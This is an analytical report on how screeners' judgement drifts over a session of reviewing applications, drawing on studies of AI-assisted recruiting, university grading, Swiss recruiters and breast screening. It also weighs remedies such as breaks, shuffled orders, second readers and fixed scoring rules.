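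Even with the right probabilities, the correction only makes up for applications that nobody read. If a recruiter becomes stricter further down the list and contacts 7% of the people there instead of 10%, the corrected rate will be 7%, and the software will learn the recruiter's drift as if it were a fact about the candidates. Recruiters will also contact people near the top too often if a high rank makes them think better of a candidate.

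Pymetrics trained its models on data about employees rather than on clicks. Each model was built by comparing at least 50 current employees in the role with random profiles from the company's database. A slower version of the feedback loop could still arise, because applicants whose applications nobody reads are never hired, so later models can't learn from them as employees.

### How far do screeners follow the machine?

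Three experiments give very different answers. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found the strongest influence in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited people in the United States through an online research platform and analysed the choices of 528 of them. For each of four jobs, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other racial group, and these four were about equally well qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. For three of the jobs, participants saw recommendations that supposedly came from AI but were set by the researchers.

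For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no AI recommendations chose more White candidates than others 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When the AI was less biased, participants' choices closely matched the rate at which it favoured each group. Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations were poor or unimportant, but the AI had still shifted many of their choices.

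These results show that people readily follow an AI's recommendation when choosing between similarly good candidates. They don't show whether people would follow it in choosing a clearly worse candidate, because the AI never recommended the unqualified one. There were four good candidates for three places, so participants could take the AI's suggestions without sacrificing quality. Participants also weren't recruited for their hiring experience, though many reported having some.

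Professional recruiters were more willing to disagree. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software job. They could earn a bonus for accurately deciding whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell’Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had AI recommendations that were correct about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions told them how accurate their AI was, and they practised on 12 applications with feedback before the main 32.

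| AI accuracy | Recruiters' decisions that matched the AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI made recruiters less attentive, so they did worse than colleagues with weaker AI. The evidence for a difference in accuracy is thin. On simple right-or-wrong decisions, the gap between the 75% and 85% groups was about one percentage point and could easily be chance. The gap was larger on a scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

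The difference in time is clearer. The weaker AI slowed recruiters down, while those with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with none. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also points out that the instructions said one system had been performing "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have affected recruiters more than the accuracy did.

Collins mainly objects that the recruiters with the better AI should have followed it more. They were right 74% of the time, and would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They overruled the AI on about 26% of applications and, by a rough calculation, were right in only about 30% of those cases. Recruiters with the weaker AI overruled it on about 47% of applications and were right about half the time, so overruling it had little effect on their accuracy.

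This does not mean employers should remove recruiters from screening. The task was to predict one test score from limited information, which suits an algorithm. Real recruiters consider things the software may not measure, and few employers know how accurate their software is.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran the third experiment during real admissions decisions at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle. They built two models that used past decisions to predict each applicant's chance of admission, expressed as a score from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate, but they were trained on data from slightly different years and gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw only one model's score, chosen at random.

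When the two models gave an applicant different scores, the gap averaged about two points. Applicants whose officers saw the higher score had a 4.4% chance of admission, compared with 4.0% for those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

The experiment rules out an effect of much more than one percentage point. One point would be about a quarter of these applicants' chance of admission. If officers' impressions follow a bell curve, it would be equivalent to a shift of 0.11 standard deviations, about as much as the English breast-screening experts drifted over their first hundred women. So the admissions result is consistent with a small influence, but not with one as large as in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where the rise from 49% to 90% is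 equivalent to about 1.3 standard deviations.

### Why the answers differ

The screeners had very different amounts of other information. Admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and knowledge of the university's priorities, and a score two points higher added little to that. Wilson and colleagues' participants had about a minute for each qualified résumé and no strong reason to prefer one over another, so even a weak hint could decide their choice.

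The advice also came in different forms. The participants saw which people the AI recommended, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw a recommendation and a figure for its accuracy. The university presented its scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not a cut-off. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether officers gave the score little weight or gave it real weight but ignored small differences. If officers ignored only small differences, a change from 3 to 9 could still matter.

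Officers could also use the admissions scores to decide which applications to read early, so the lack of a clear effect offers some reassurance about reading order. But every applicant still got a human review, so the experiment did not test what happens when a low rank leaves an application unread.

A recruiter with 120 applications and a minute for each has the experience of the admissions officers but works more like the online participants. So professional judgement may not protect candidates as well here as it seemed to at the university. It probably protects them best when the recruiter has a specific reason to disagree with the software, and hardly at all when candidates are nearly tied.

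Recruiters may also underestimate the software's influence. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in recruiting. The interviewees generally believed they kept the final say, but they described using AI to write job requirements, draw up interview questions and scoring guides, and summarise conversations with candidates. A recruiter who overrules the AI's recommendation may still be judging the candidate by criteria that the AI wrote.

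### Would a tired recruiter rely on the ranking more?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect it. In Dell’Acqua's model, a recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation or pay a cost in effort to find the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1 and checking costs 0.1, it makes sense to check any recommendation with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The recruiter will therefore check one that has a 15% chance of being wrong. If tiredness raises the cost of checking to 0.2, the recruiter will accept the same recommendation unchecked, and 15% of such decisions will be mistakes. (In the model, better AI can lower the quality of decisions for the same reason, because it makes checking seem less worthwhile.)

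None of the three experiments was designed to test whether reliance grows over a long session. Dell’Acqua came closest by comparing the first and second halves of the main task, and found that the benefit of having AI hardly changed. Match rates are not available for each half, but for recruiters with perfect AI they can be worked out from accuracy, because a decision that matches perfect AI is always correct. These recruiters were right about 84% of the time in the first half and 86% in the second, so they followed the AI only slightly more, if at all.

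This is weak evidence against growing reliance, because the sessions were short. At 20 seconds each, 44 applications take about 15 minutes. Recruiters without AI worked at almost the same speed throughout, so there is little sign that they were tired.

Ordinary hiring records also would not show whether recruiters come to rely more on the software's ranking or just become stricter as they read. On a ranked list, the candidates read late are also the ones the software rated poorly, so either change would lead to more rejections among them. To separate the two, researchers would have to show recruiters the software's scores but present the applications in random order. A recruiter who had only become stricter would then reject more late candidates whatever their scores, while one who relied more on the software would reject more low-scoring candidates and pass more high-scoring ones.

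### Rankings designed for a human second stage

Most ranking software orders candidates by predicted quality. That order is right if the employer will simply hire from the top. In *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Xu and Zhang argue that it is wrong if people will examine the candidates further. An interviewer can turn down a bad candidate with only one interview wasted, so the software can rank riskier candidates higher.

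Suppose an employer has one job and six interview places. Safe candidates all have a suitability of 70. Risky candidates are equally likely to be a 90 or a 40, so a conventional ranking puts them below the safe ones, with an average of 65. If the employer interviews six safe candidates, it hires a 70. If it replaces one of them with a risky candidate, and the interview reveals that candidate's true suitability, it hires a 90 half the time and a 70 otherwise. The expected hire is then an 80, ten points better, even though the average quality of the shortlist falls slightly.

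Xu and Zhang took an algorithm that chose people to hire while limiting differences in selection rates between groups, and adapted it to choose people to interview. They tested it on data from almost 8,000 employees of a large company. The new version cut interviewing costs by 11% while meeting its goals for quality and bias, according to *To hire the right job candidate*, a University of Florida news release about the study.

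The same reasoning could help the strong candidate in 80th place, if the software also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose it predicts a suitability of 51 for this candidate, with a standard deviation of 15 points because the CV is so unusual. Another candidate has a prediction of 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The candidate with the unusual CV has about a 10% chance of reaching the bar of 70, compared with about 2% for the other. That candidate would therefore rank lower by expected suitability but well ahead by the chance of reaching the bar.

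This approach depends on how well people judge the candidates at the next stage. If the interviews in the example revealed nothing, the employer would have to choose at random, and the average hire from six risky candidates would be a 65, worse than the 70 from safe candidates. The people at the next stage may also be biased. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) show in a formal model that adding a biased human decision-maker can reverse the usual relationships between an algorithm's design and the resulting decisions. When a ranking favors risky candidates, recruiters therefore need to read the applications carefully. A recruiter who skims them or accepts the software's order will pass the risks on to the interviewers.

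## Which candidates lose when judgement drifts?

Who loses from drift depends on the order in which the recruiter reads candidates' applications and on how the recruiter judges them when tired or hurried. It also depends on whether the concern is individual fairness (treating similar candidates similarly) or group fairness (groups such as men and women faring comparably, for example by having similar pass rates).

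Drift can give equally good applicants different chances even when it leaves the pass rates of groups equal. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half from group A and half from group B, and the two groups are equally suitable. The recruiter passes 5% of the first half of the pile, then becomes harsher by half a standard deviation and passes only 1.6% of the second half. If the pile is in random order, each group has about 250 people in each half, so both groups have a pass rate of about 3.3%. But an applicant in the first half is three times as likely to pass as an equally good applicant in the second.

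The groups fare equally here, as in the model by Alvarez and colleagues, only because the order is unrelated to group membership and the recruiter judges both groups by the same standard. Drift can harm a group when either condition fails.

Even a random order spreads the groups evenly through the pile only on average. If 24 of the recruiter's 120 applicants belong to a minority, about one shuffle in nine will put at least 16 of them in the same half.

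### Is a random order fair to the last person in the pile?

Someone has to be screened last, and in a random order every applicant runs the same risk. An applicant who draws the 120th place might seem to have no more reason to complain than someone who loses a coin toss for the last concert ticket.

Comparing a random screening order to a fair coin toss is too generous to the employer. A coin toss is a reasonable way to allocate something that people cannot divide, and it settles a tie between people with equal claims. A late place in the order does harm only because the recruiter's standard has moved, which the employer may be able to prevent. Because of that drift, a late candidate can lose to a less suitable early one, and neither will ever know. A random order is therefore a fair way to distribute drift that the employer cannot avoid, but it doesn't excuse drift that the employer could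 easily have avoided.

A random order has a clearer advantage for people who apply many times. Suppose someone with average chances applies for 20 jobs, and every recruiter passes 5% of the first half of the pile and 1.6% of the second. This person's chance of at least one interview is 64% if they are always in the first half, 28% if they are always in the second, and 49% if the order is random each time. A person whose surname begins with Z may be near the 28% if recruiters sort by last name, which some officers could do at the company that Alvarez and colleagues studied.

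### When one group comes late

The order in which people are assessed can be related to group membership without anybody intending it. If a recruiter reads applications as they arrive, people who heard about the job from a friend inside the firm may come first. On the Israeli parole boards, prisoners without a lawyer tended to come later in the session.

Suppose that 70% of group A but only 30% of group B are in the first half of the pile, with the same pass rates as before:

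group A: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1.6% = 4.0%

group B: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1.6% = 2.6%

Group B's pass rate is 66% of group A's, although the groups are equally suitable and the recruiter may not know who belongs to which. That is well below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb under which a pass rate below 80% of the most successful group's is a sign that a selection procedure may be disadvantaging a group.

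The rule's official standing is now in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies have used for decades. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 but that no final rule had yet appeared. The ratio is still a convenient way to describe the size of a gap.

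How far it falls depends on the strength of the drift. The table keeps the 70/30 split and uses pass rates from two field studies. It applies the rates from the very start and end of a session to the whole first and second halves, which exaggerates the gap in both studies' rows.

| Pass rates, early and late | Group mostly read early | Group mostly read late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1.6%, as in the example | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.66 |
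| 4.66% and 3.24%, as in English breast screening | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.87 |
| 60% and 30%, as in the newer parole data | 51% | 39% | 0.76 |

With the pass rates in the example, a split of about 61/39 is enough to bring the ratio below 0.8. If the drift were as mild as in breast screening, even a 70/30 split would not be enough to do so.

An employer would struggle to notice any of this from its own records. It would need about 2,700 applicants from each group, or the applications for 45 vacancies like the recruiter's, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4.0% and 2.6%.

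If the recruiter grows more erratic instead of harsher, group A loses places instead. In the earlier example of growing random error, 3.1% of the early candidates and 6.9% of the late ones got through. With the same 70/30 split, 4.2% of group A and 5.8% of group B would get through. Group B gains places overall, but its best members are more likely to lose theirs to weaker members who get lucky.

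### Grading from A to Z

The largest study of judgements made in a non-random order comes from university grading. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, used records from a large American public university between 2014 and 2022. Canvas, the software in which students hand in work and teachers mark it, lists students by surname by default, as do its main competitors. A teacher who works down the list therefore marks Anderson before Zhang.

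Pei and colleagues converted every score to standard deviations from the average for that assignment. They also allowed for the grader, the student's earlier results and the student's background. Compared with the first ten pieces that a grader marked, scores fell steadily:

| Place in the grader's sequence | Change in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 11th to 20th | −0.05 |
| 21st to 30th | −0.08 |
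| 31st to 40th | −0.11 |
| 41st to 50th | −0.15 |
| 51st to 60th | −0.21 |

If a recruiter became harsher by 0.21 standard deviations, a bar that passed 5% of applicants at the start would pass about 3.2%.

Drift may not explain the whole decline, since graders could choose which work to leave until last. The decline was slightly steeper, at 0.26, among graders whose order had almost no connection with surnames, but their order was not random either, and they may have put off weak or unfinished work. When the researchers dropped the latest tenth of submissions, the decline shrank from 0.21 to 0.18, so late submissions account for only a little of it. Smaller studies they cite found no clear link between grading order and scores.

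The comparison by surname is more convincing because students do not choose their surnames to suit a grader. Pei and colleagues found that students with surnames from A to E scored 0.016 standard deviations higher when graders followed the alphabet than when they did not, while those from U to Z scored 0.017 lower. About 5% of graders worked from Z to A, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2024), and the advantage then switched to the end of the alphabet. That reversal would be hard to explain by differences between the students.

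In the text of their paper, Pei and colleagues describe these effects as about ten times larger, at roughly 0.15 standard deviations, but the smaller figures from their regression results are almost certainly correct. The university's account gives the total gap as 0.6 points out of 100, which matches a gap of 0.033 standard deviations if scores have a standard deviation of about 18 points. The larger figures would require a standard deviation of about two points, which is implausibly small. The smaller gap also roughly fits the table above, because most sequences are short and few students are 51st in line.

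Losing 0.6 points on every assignment lowers a student's course grade by 0.6 points, because the grade is an average. The loss does not grow with each assignment, though KQED, an American public broadcaster, suggests that the small penalties can add up to the difference between an A-minus and a B-plus. The penalties would cancel out if the grading order changed each time. If letter grades are four points wide, a gap of 0.6 points would change the grade of about one student in seven.

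Comparing average grades would not have revealed the penalty, because students from U to Z had the highest average scores and those from A to E had the lowest. Without the effect of alphabetical order, the U to Z students would have scored slightly higher still.

Surnames are also related to ethnicity, so alphabetical order puts some groups later than others. Asian students made up 31% of the U-to-Z group but 14% of the A-to-E group, and international students made up 25% and 8%. At this university, the effect on these groups was tiny. Even if half of all students had surnames in A to E and the other half in U to Z, the order would lower Asian students' scores relative to everyone else's by less than 0.01 standard deviations. Alphabetical order mainly disadvantages individuals with late surnames, whatever their ethnicity.

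The evidence that grading also became less accurate is weaker. Students whose work was graded later were more likely to request a new grade, with about three more requests per 1,000 pieces of work in places 51 to 60 than in the first ten. Pei and colleagues take this as a sign of poorer grading, but some of the complaints may have caused the late position. They defined a piece's place by the last time the grader changed its score, so a piece whose score changed after a complaint would move to the end of the sequence. The surname comparison largely avoids this problem and shows a much smaller effect. When graders followed the alphabet, students with surnames from A to E made about three fewer requests per 10,000 pieces, and there was no clear increase among students from U to Z.

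### When one group is small

In the first version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues proved that when one group is smaller than the other, a random order spreads fatigue unequally between the first few candidates of each group. This seems to contradict their later result.

If five candidates, one from a minority and four from the majority, are placed in random order, the minority candidate comes third on average. The first majority candidate has an average position of 1.2, coming second only when the minority candidate is first. In a randomly ordered pile of 120 with 24 minority candidates, the third minority candidate comes at about position 15 on average, and the third majority candidate at about position 4.

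There is no contradiction, because the average position of all the minority candidates is the same as that of all the majority candidates. If the recruiter reads the whole pile, drift affects both groups equally. The difference matters when the recruiter needs three people from each group and stops after finding them. The recruiter will usually find the three majority candidates while fresh and the three minority candidates later. (The difference is smaller if the recruiter skips majority applications once their places are full.)

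Minority candidates are still more likely to get through overall. With three places reserved for 24 people, one in eight succeeds, compared with one in 32 of the majority. But drift harms them indirectly. If the recruiter has become harsher, minority candidates must be better than majority candidates to reach the same minimum score. If the recruiter has become more erratic, more of the minority candidates who get through will have done so by luck, and they may do worse at interview. The employer could then wrongly conclude that the minority is less able, when the difference arose because the recruiter read its applications later.

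### Faster reading and stereotypes

Reviewing candidates in random order also fails to protect a group that the recruiter judges more harshly when tired or hurried. The best-known evidence comes from real recruiters in Switzerland, although it concerns the time of day rather than the time since a break.

Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms*, followed recruiters on Job-Room, the website of the Swiss public employment service. Recruiters enter a job's requirements, get a list of jobseekers and open some of the profiles, where they can click a button to get the person's contact details. The data covered 43,352 recruiters, 452,729 searches and 3.4 million opened profiles between March and December 2017.

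Researchers usually test for discrimination by sending employers invented CVs that differ only in a name or another sign of origin. Hangartner and colleagues instead compared real jobseekers who appeared in the same search, using machine learning to control for everything a recruiter could see in a profile. Because this was not a randomised experiment, hidden differences between jobseekers could bias the results. That risk is smaller than usual, since the recruiters had not met the jobseekers and saw little that the researchers did not.

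The Swiss National Science Foundation's *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites* reports that recruiters were 4% to 19% less likely to contact people from immigrant and ethnic minority groups than similar people from the majority, depending on the country of origin. The average penalty for immigrants was 6.5%. There was no gender gap on average, but women were 7% less likely to be contacted in the five occupations with the fewest women, and 13% more likely in the five with the most. It cautions that the results may not hold for all Swiss jobseekers, since the site had relatively few management jobs.

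According to *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021), a press release from LSE, where Hangartner worked, recruiters spent less time on every CV between 11 am and noon and between 5 and 6 pm. In those hours, the penalty for immigrants and ethnic minorities was up to 20% larger.

That increase is relative, so a 20% rise takes the average penalty from 6.5% to 7.8%. For every 1,000 contacts that Swiss jobseekers receive, a similar group of immigrants receives 935 at the average penalty and 922 at the larger one. The hour of the day therefore accounts for at most about 13 lost contacts, compared with the 65 lost at the average penalty.

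Recruiters read all profiles faster at certain hours, and the faster reading went with a larger penalty for some candidates. They did not spend noticeably less time on minority profiles than on others, so an employer that looked for discrimination by comparing reading times between groups would miss it.

One possible reason is that people who take in less about a candidate rely more on what they already believe. Suppose a recruiter wrongly believes that immigrants are four points less suitable on average. The less reliable a candidate's score is, the more the recruiter's best guess depends on the supposed average of the group:

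penalty = (1 − reliability) × believed difference between the groups

With a reliability of 0.50, an immigrant loses two points. If faster reading lowers the reliability to 0.40, the immigrant loses 2.4 points, or 20% more. A recruiter who simply disliked immigrants and took two points off each of them would do so at any reading speed, so the Swiss pattern is some evidence that stereotypes are involved. Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler suggest that the bias is unconscious and has more influence when people are tired or want to go home, but the calculation is the same for a recruiter who holds the belief consciously.

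None of this measures drift, because a recruiter who opens a profile at 11.30 may have been screening for two hours or two minutes. Long sessions were probably rare on the site, since recruiters opened about seven or eight profiles per search and an average of 78 each in ten months. If they were tired before lunch, the rest of their work was the more likely cause. Hangartner and colleagues say that the same recruiter decided differently at different hours, so the pattern does not come only from different people working at different times. However, the kinds of jobs recruiters were filling might also have varied over the day.

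The result matters for drift because screeners also speed up within a session, as the English and Norwegian radiologists did. If recruiters do the same, and faster reading makes them rely more on stereotypes, minority candidates will lose more in the second half of the pile, even if the pile is in random order. They may also lose more if a hurried recruiter relies on biased recommendations from software. Suppose the penalty is 10% in the first half and 12% in the second, an increase of a fifth, as in the worst Swiss hours. The average penalty is then 11%, and a recruiter who stayed fresh throughout would still impose 10%.

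## What reduces drift or its effects?

Some remedies are meant to keep a recruiter's judgement steady, and others to limit the effects when it drifts. For the recruiter with 120 applications, removing a six-point drift would raise the average suitability of the six people selected by only about 0.1 points, whereas the recruiter's ordinary error lowers it by about six points. A remedy that also reduces ordinary error is therefore usually more useful to the employer than one that deals only with drift.

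### Breaks and session limits

A break reduces drift if the recruiter returns to the earlier standard afterwards. If a recruiter reading 120 applications becomes one point stricter with every 20, and a break after every 40 restores the original standard, the largest gap between two candidates falls from six points to two. The recruiter is still two points harsher on the 40th candidate than on the 41st. Two 15-minute breaks would extend two hours of reading to two and a half.

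In English breast screening, breaks only partly reverse the fall in experts' recall rates over a session, and reversing it does not improve accuracy. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that recall rates began at about 5% after at least eight hours away from reading, compared with 4.7% when they counted every break of 20 minutes or more. Experts found no more cancers early in the working day, and they correctly cleared a smaller share of healthy women, 95.3% in the first 30 cases compared with 96.5% after the 90th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference in recall rates between the start of a session and the 200th case would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

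Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases in a row with few interruptions, and take breaks when they choose. They contrast this with airport baggage screening and cervical screening, where laboratory research led to compulsory breaks, which in cervical screening come every 10 to 15 minutes. They add that baggage screeners felt more engaged when they could decide when to stop.

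The case for self-chosen breaks is weaker in hiring, where nobody knows whether the early standard or the late one is better. Recruiters may also fail to notice that they need a break. None of the Israeli parole board members who answered a survey had noticed the decline in their rulings. But there is little evidence for a strict limit either. The raters of spoken English in Ling and colleagues' study did best with two-hour sessions, long enough to read all 120 applications.

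### A different order for each recruiter

Averaging two recruiters' scores reduces the effect of drift if each reads the pile in a separate random order, because a candidate who comes late for one will often come early for the other. If both read in the same order, averaging does not reduce the drift they share. In the earlier example, drift adds about 3 to the variance of the scores, and averaging across two separate random orders halves that to about 1.5.

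If two recruiters assessed the candidates in opposite orders, this would completely remove the effect of drift on the ranking, since every candidate would lose about three points on average. But this works only if both recruiters drift at the same steady rate, and the English experts' rate was not steady, since their recall rate fell fastest in the first 40 cases. Reversing the order for one of the two experts also did not lead them to find more cancers. Opposite orders keep the same neighbours together, so a candidate placed between two outstanding ones would follow an outstanding one in both directions. A fresh shuffle would probably separate them. An ordering algorithm like the one Echterhoff and colleagues proposed for admissions files is designed to balance the influence of neighbours.

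Shuffling applications has almost no downside if the recruiters read them all. If they stop early, they may miss stronger candidates whom a ranked list would tend to put first. An employer could compromise by shuffling within broad bands, so that recruiters read the software's top 40 in random order before moving on to the next 40.

### A second reader

A second reader reduces both drift and ordinary error. With the noise in the earlier examples, averaging two recruiters' scores would raise the average suitability of the people selected by about 2.2 points, more than twenty times the gain from removing the drift. The second reading would take another two hours.

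The employer could get most of that gain with less reading. If the second recruiter spent half an hour reading only the 30 applications the first scored highest, the employer would miss about one in forty of the people a full second reading would select. These would be good candidates the first recruiter had badly underrated.

If the recruiters say yes or no instead of giving scores, the employer has to decide what to do when they disagree. In the table, six of the 120 candidates are suitable, and each recruiter is assumed to pass 80% of suitable candidates and 20% of unsuitable ones, with mistakes unrelated to the other recruiter's.

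| Who goes forward | Suitable people passed | Unsuitable people passed |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone whom a single recruiter passes | 4.8 | 23 |
| Anyone whom either recruiter passes | 5.8 | 41 |
| Only those whom both recruiters pass | 3.8 | 5 |

Requiring a yes from both screeners makes sense when interviews are expensive, and accepting a yes from either makes sense when missing a good candidate is worse. Both rules raise sensitivity (d') from 1.68 to about 2.1. The English breast-screening programme instead settled disagreements by arbitration.

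A second opinion is less useful if both recruiters tend to make the same mistakes. Two recruiters who dislike career gaps will reject the same people. A recruiter may also copy a colleague's decision if it is visible, as it was to second readers at most English screening centres. An employer can prevent this by hiding the first recruiter's scores from the second.

### One criterion at a time

Four recruiters with 120 applications and four criteria could each score one criterion for all 120 candidates, instead of reading 30 whole applications each. Each recruiter still makes 120 judgements, but a strict recruiter is now strict with everyone, so differences in strictness no longer affect the ranking. These differences are worth removing because they made up about a fifth of the variance in the Spokane ratings of teaching applicants.

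Wang and colleagues compared the two arrangements using theory, simulations and experiments with online workers. Scoring one criterion across many applicants gave evaluators a better sense of where each applicant stood in the pool. This benefit was uncertain beforehand because evaluators might have remembered only the last few applicants, however many they had seen.

Employers can also shuffle the candidates separately for each criterion, so that nobody comes last on everything. If the four criteria count equally and the recruiters drift at the same rate, this cuts the variance from drift to a quarter of what a single order would produce. Wang and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. It is worth trying because the Behavioural Insights Team found that the first answer had an advantage on every question, and a fixed order would give the same candidate that advantage each time.

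Having each recruiter score only one part of the applications is slower than having one person read each application in full. Someone who reads a whole application can stop when they see that the candidate lacks an essential qualification, but a recruiter who scores only writing samples still has to read that candidate's sample. Wang and colleagues expected reading whole applications to save the most effort when the criteria are closely related, because one criterion can then stand in for another.

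The effect on bias was mixed. Suppose one of the four recruiters takes eight points off immigrants. If each recruiter reads whole files, a quarter of the immigrants lose eight points and the rest lose nothing. If each recruiter scores one criterion and the final score is the average, every immigrant loses two points. Which is worse depends on how close the candidates are to the cutoff. Scoring by criterion lets the employer hide details a recruiter doesn't need, such as a name, but it suits only criteria that recruiters can judge separately. An unusual career may make sense only to somebody who reads the whole application.

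### Fixed scoring rules

After scoring each criterion, a recruiter still has to combine the scores, and may give education more weight for one candidate than for the next. A fixed rule applies the same weights to every candidate. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested how much this consistency matters by comparing experts' judgments with scores combined using random weights.

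Yu and Kuncel used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company and a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, group discussions, tests and work exercises. They had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared this overall rating with what supervisors later thought of the candidates' work.

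For the random rule, a computer drew seven weights between 0 and 0.5 and applied them to all the candidates, then repeated this 10,000 times with new weights. In another test, it drew new weights for every candidate. The table shows how strongly each method's overall scores correlated with the supervisors' ratings, with averages for the random methods.

| Method | Financial company | Food retailer, 1980–88 | Food retailer, 1989–99 |
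|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, same for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Sum of the seven ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Random weights beat the experts in 77% of the draws at the financial company and in every draw at the retailer. They work because candidates who are strong on one quality tend to be fairly strong on the others, so any positive weights produce a similar ranking. (The best possible weights look slightly better than they would in practice, because Yu and Kuncel fitted them to the same candidates.)

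A standard model of human judgement, the lens model, explains how experts could do worse. If experts have no useful insight beyond the seven ratings, it reduces to:

accuracy = quality of the weights × predictability of performance × consistency

For the retailer's earlier candidates, predictability is 0.40, which is the accuracy the best weights achieve. The simple sum is perfectly consistent and reaches 0.33, so the quality of its weights is about 0.83 (0.33 / 0.40). If the experts' weights were equally good, their consistency would have to be as low as about 0.48 to bring their accuracy down to 0.16. Poor weights are an unlikely explanation, because even the worst of the 10,000 random sets of weights reached 0.20. The experts must have changed their weights from case to case, counted a good quality against people, or relied on misleading information from outside the ratings.

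This does not show that any individual expert was that inconsistent. The retailer's earlier records came from 23 assessors, each with too few candidates to analyze separately, so part of the inconsistency may come from differences in their standards. Drawing new weights for each candidate is also a very low benchmark, because a good candidate can get a higher score just by drawing larger weights. The paper's report that this method beat the experts in only 8.5% of draws for the retailer's earlier candidates also looks wrong, because the two averages are the same.

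A fixed rule removes drift only from the last step, when the scores are combined. If a tired recruiter scores every criterion lower, the rule simply adds up the lower scores. It also can't account for something rare and decisive, such as evidence of fraud. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts can spot such cases, but argue that people see exceptions too often.

Many people find rules of this kind impersonal or unfair, so Yu and Kuncel suggest ways to keep human judgement in the process. Assessors could choose the weights and let a computer apply them, or see an analysis of the weights they have been using. The employer could include the expert's overall rating as one more item in the rule, or use the rule to shortlist candidates for experts to choose from. The simplest option is to add up the scores. In these records, the total predicted performance at least as well as the experts did.

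### Correcting the scores afterwards

Wang and Pananjady propose a statistical correction for a screener who is still learning what the pool is like. In their model, a candidate's score depends on their position in the order and on how they rank among the candidates seen so far:

score = rank so far ÷ (position + 1) + random error

The weakest candidate has the lowest rank. The first candidate screened has nobody to be compared with, so they get 0.50, apart from random error, however good they are.

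In an example with no random error, four candidates are read in the order A, B, C, D. From weakest to strongest, they are A, D, B, C.

| Candidate | True rank (1 = weakest) | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| D | 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |

D has the lowest score, although A is weaker. The screener gave A a middling score because they had not yet seen anyone else, and gave D a low one because two strong candidates had raised the standard.

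The correction works backwards from each score to the rank that the screener must have had in mind. It multiplies the score by the position plus one, rounds to the nearest possible rank and inserts the candidate at that place in a list:

1. A: 0.50 × 2 = 1, so the list is A.
2. B: 0.67 × 3 = 2, so B goes second from the bottom: A, B.
3. C: 0.75 × 4 = 3, so C goes third: A, B, C.
4. D: 0.40 × 5 = 2, so D goes second: A, D, B, C.

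This is the true order. Small random errors don't change it, since a score of 0.45 for D would still round to second place. A score of 0.55 would put D third and make the final list wrong.

A different scoring scale would not solve the problem. If scores depend only on position and rank so far, some order of four or more candidates will give a worse candidate a higher score than a better one. In the example, someone who comes fourth and ranks second from the bottom needs to score above the first candidate. But if the best candidate had come first and the second best fourth, the fourth would rank third from the bottom and need to score below the first. The first candidate gets the same score in both orders, so the better of the two fourth candidates would have to get the lower score.

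Wang and Pananjady tested the correction on online workers who judged the sizes of circles. The workers saw the circles one at a time, placed each in a tenth of the range from smallest to largest, and could not change earlier answers. In one test, 50 workers saw five circles in an order designed to mislead. The last circle was larger than the first, but followed three much larger ones. Only ten workers gave it a higher score than the first. Of the 25 who correctly remembered which was larger, 16 still scored the two the wrong way round.

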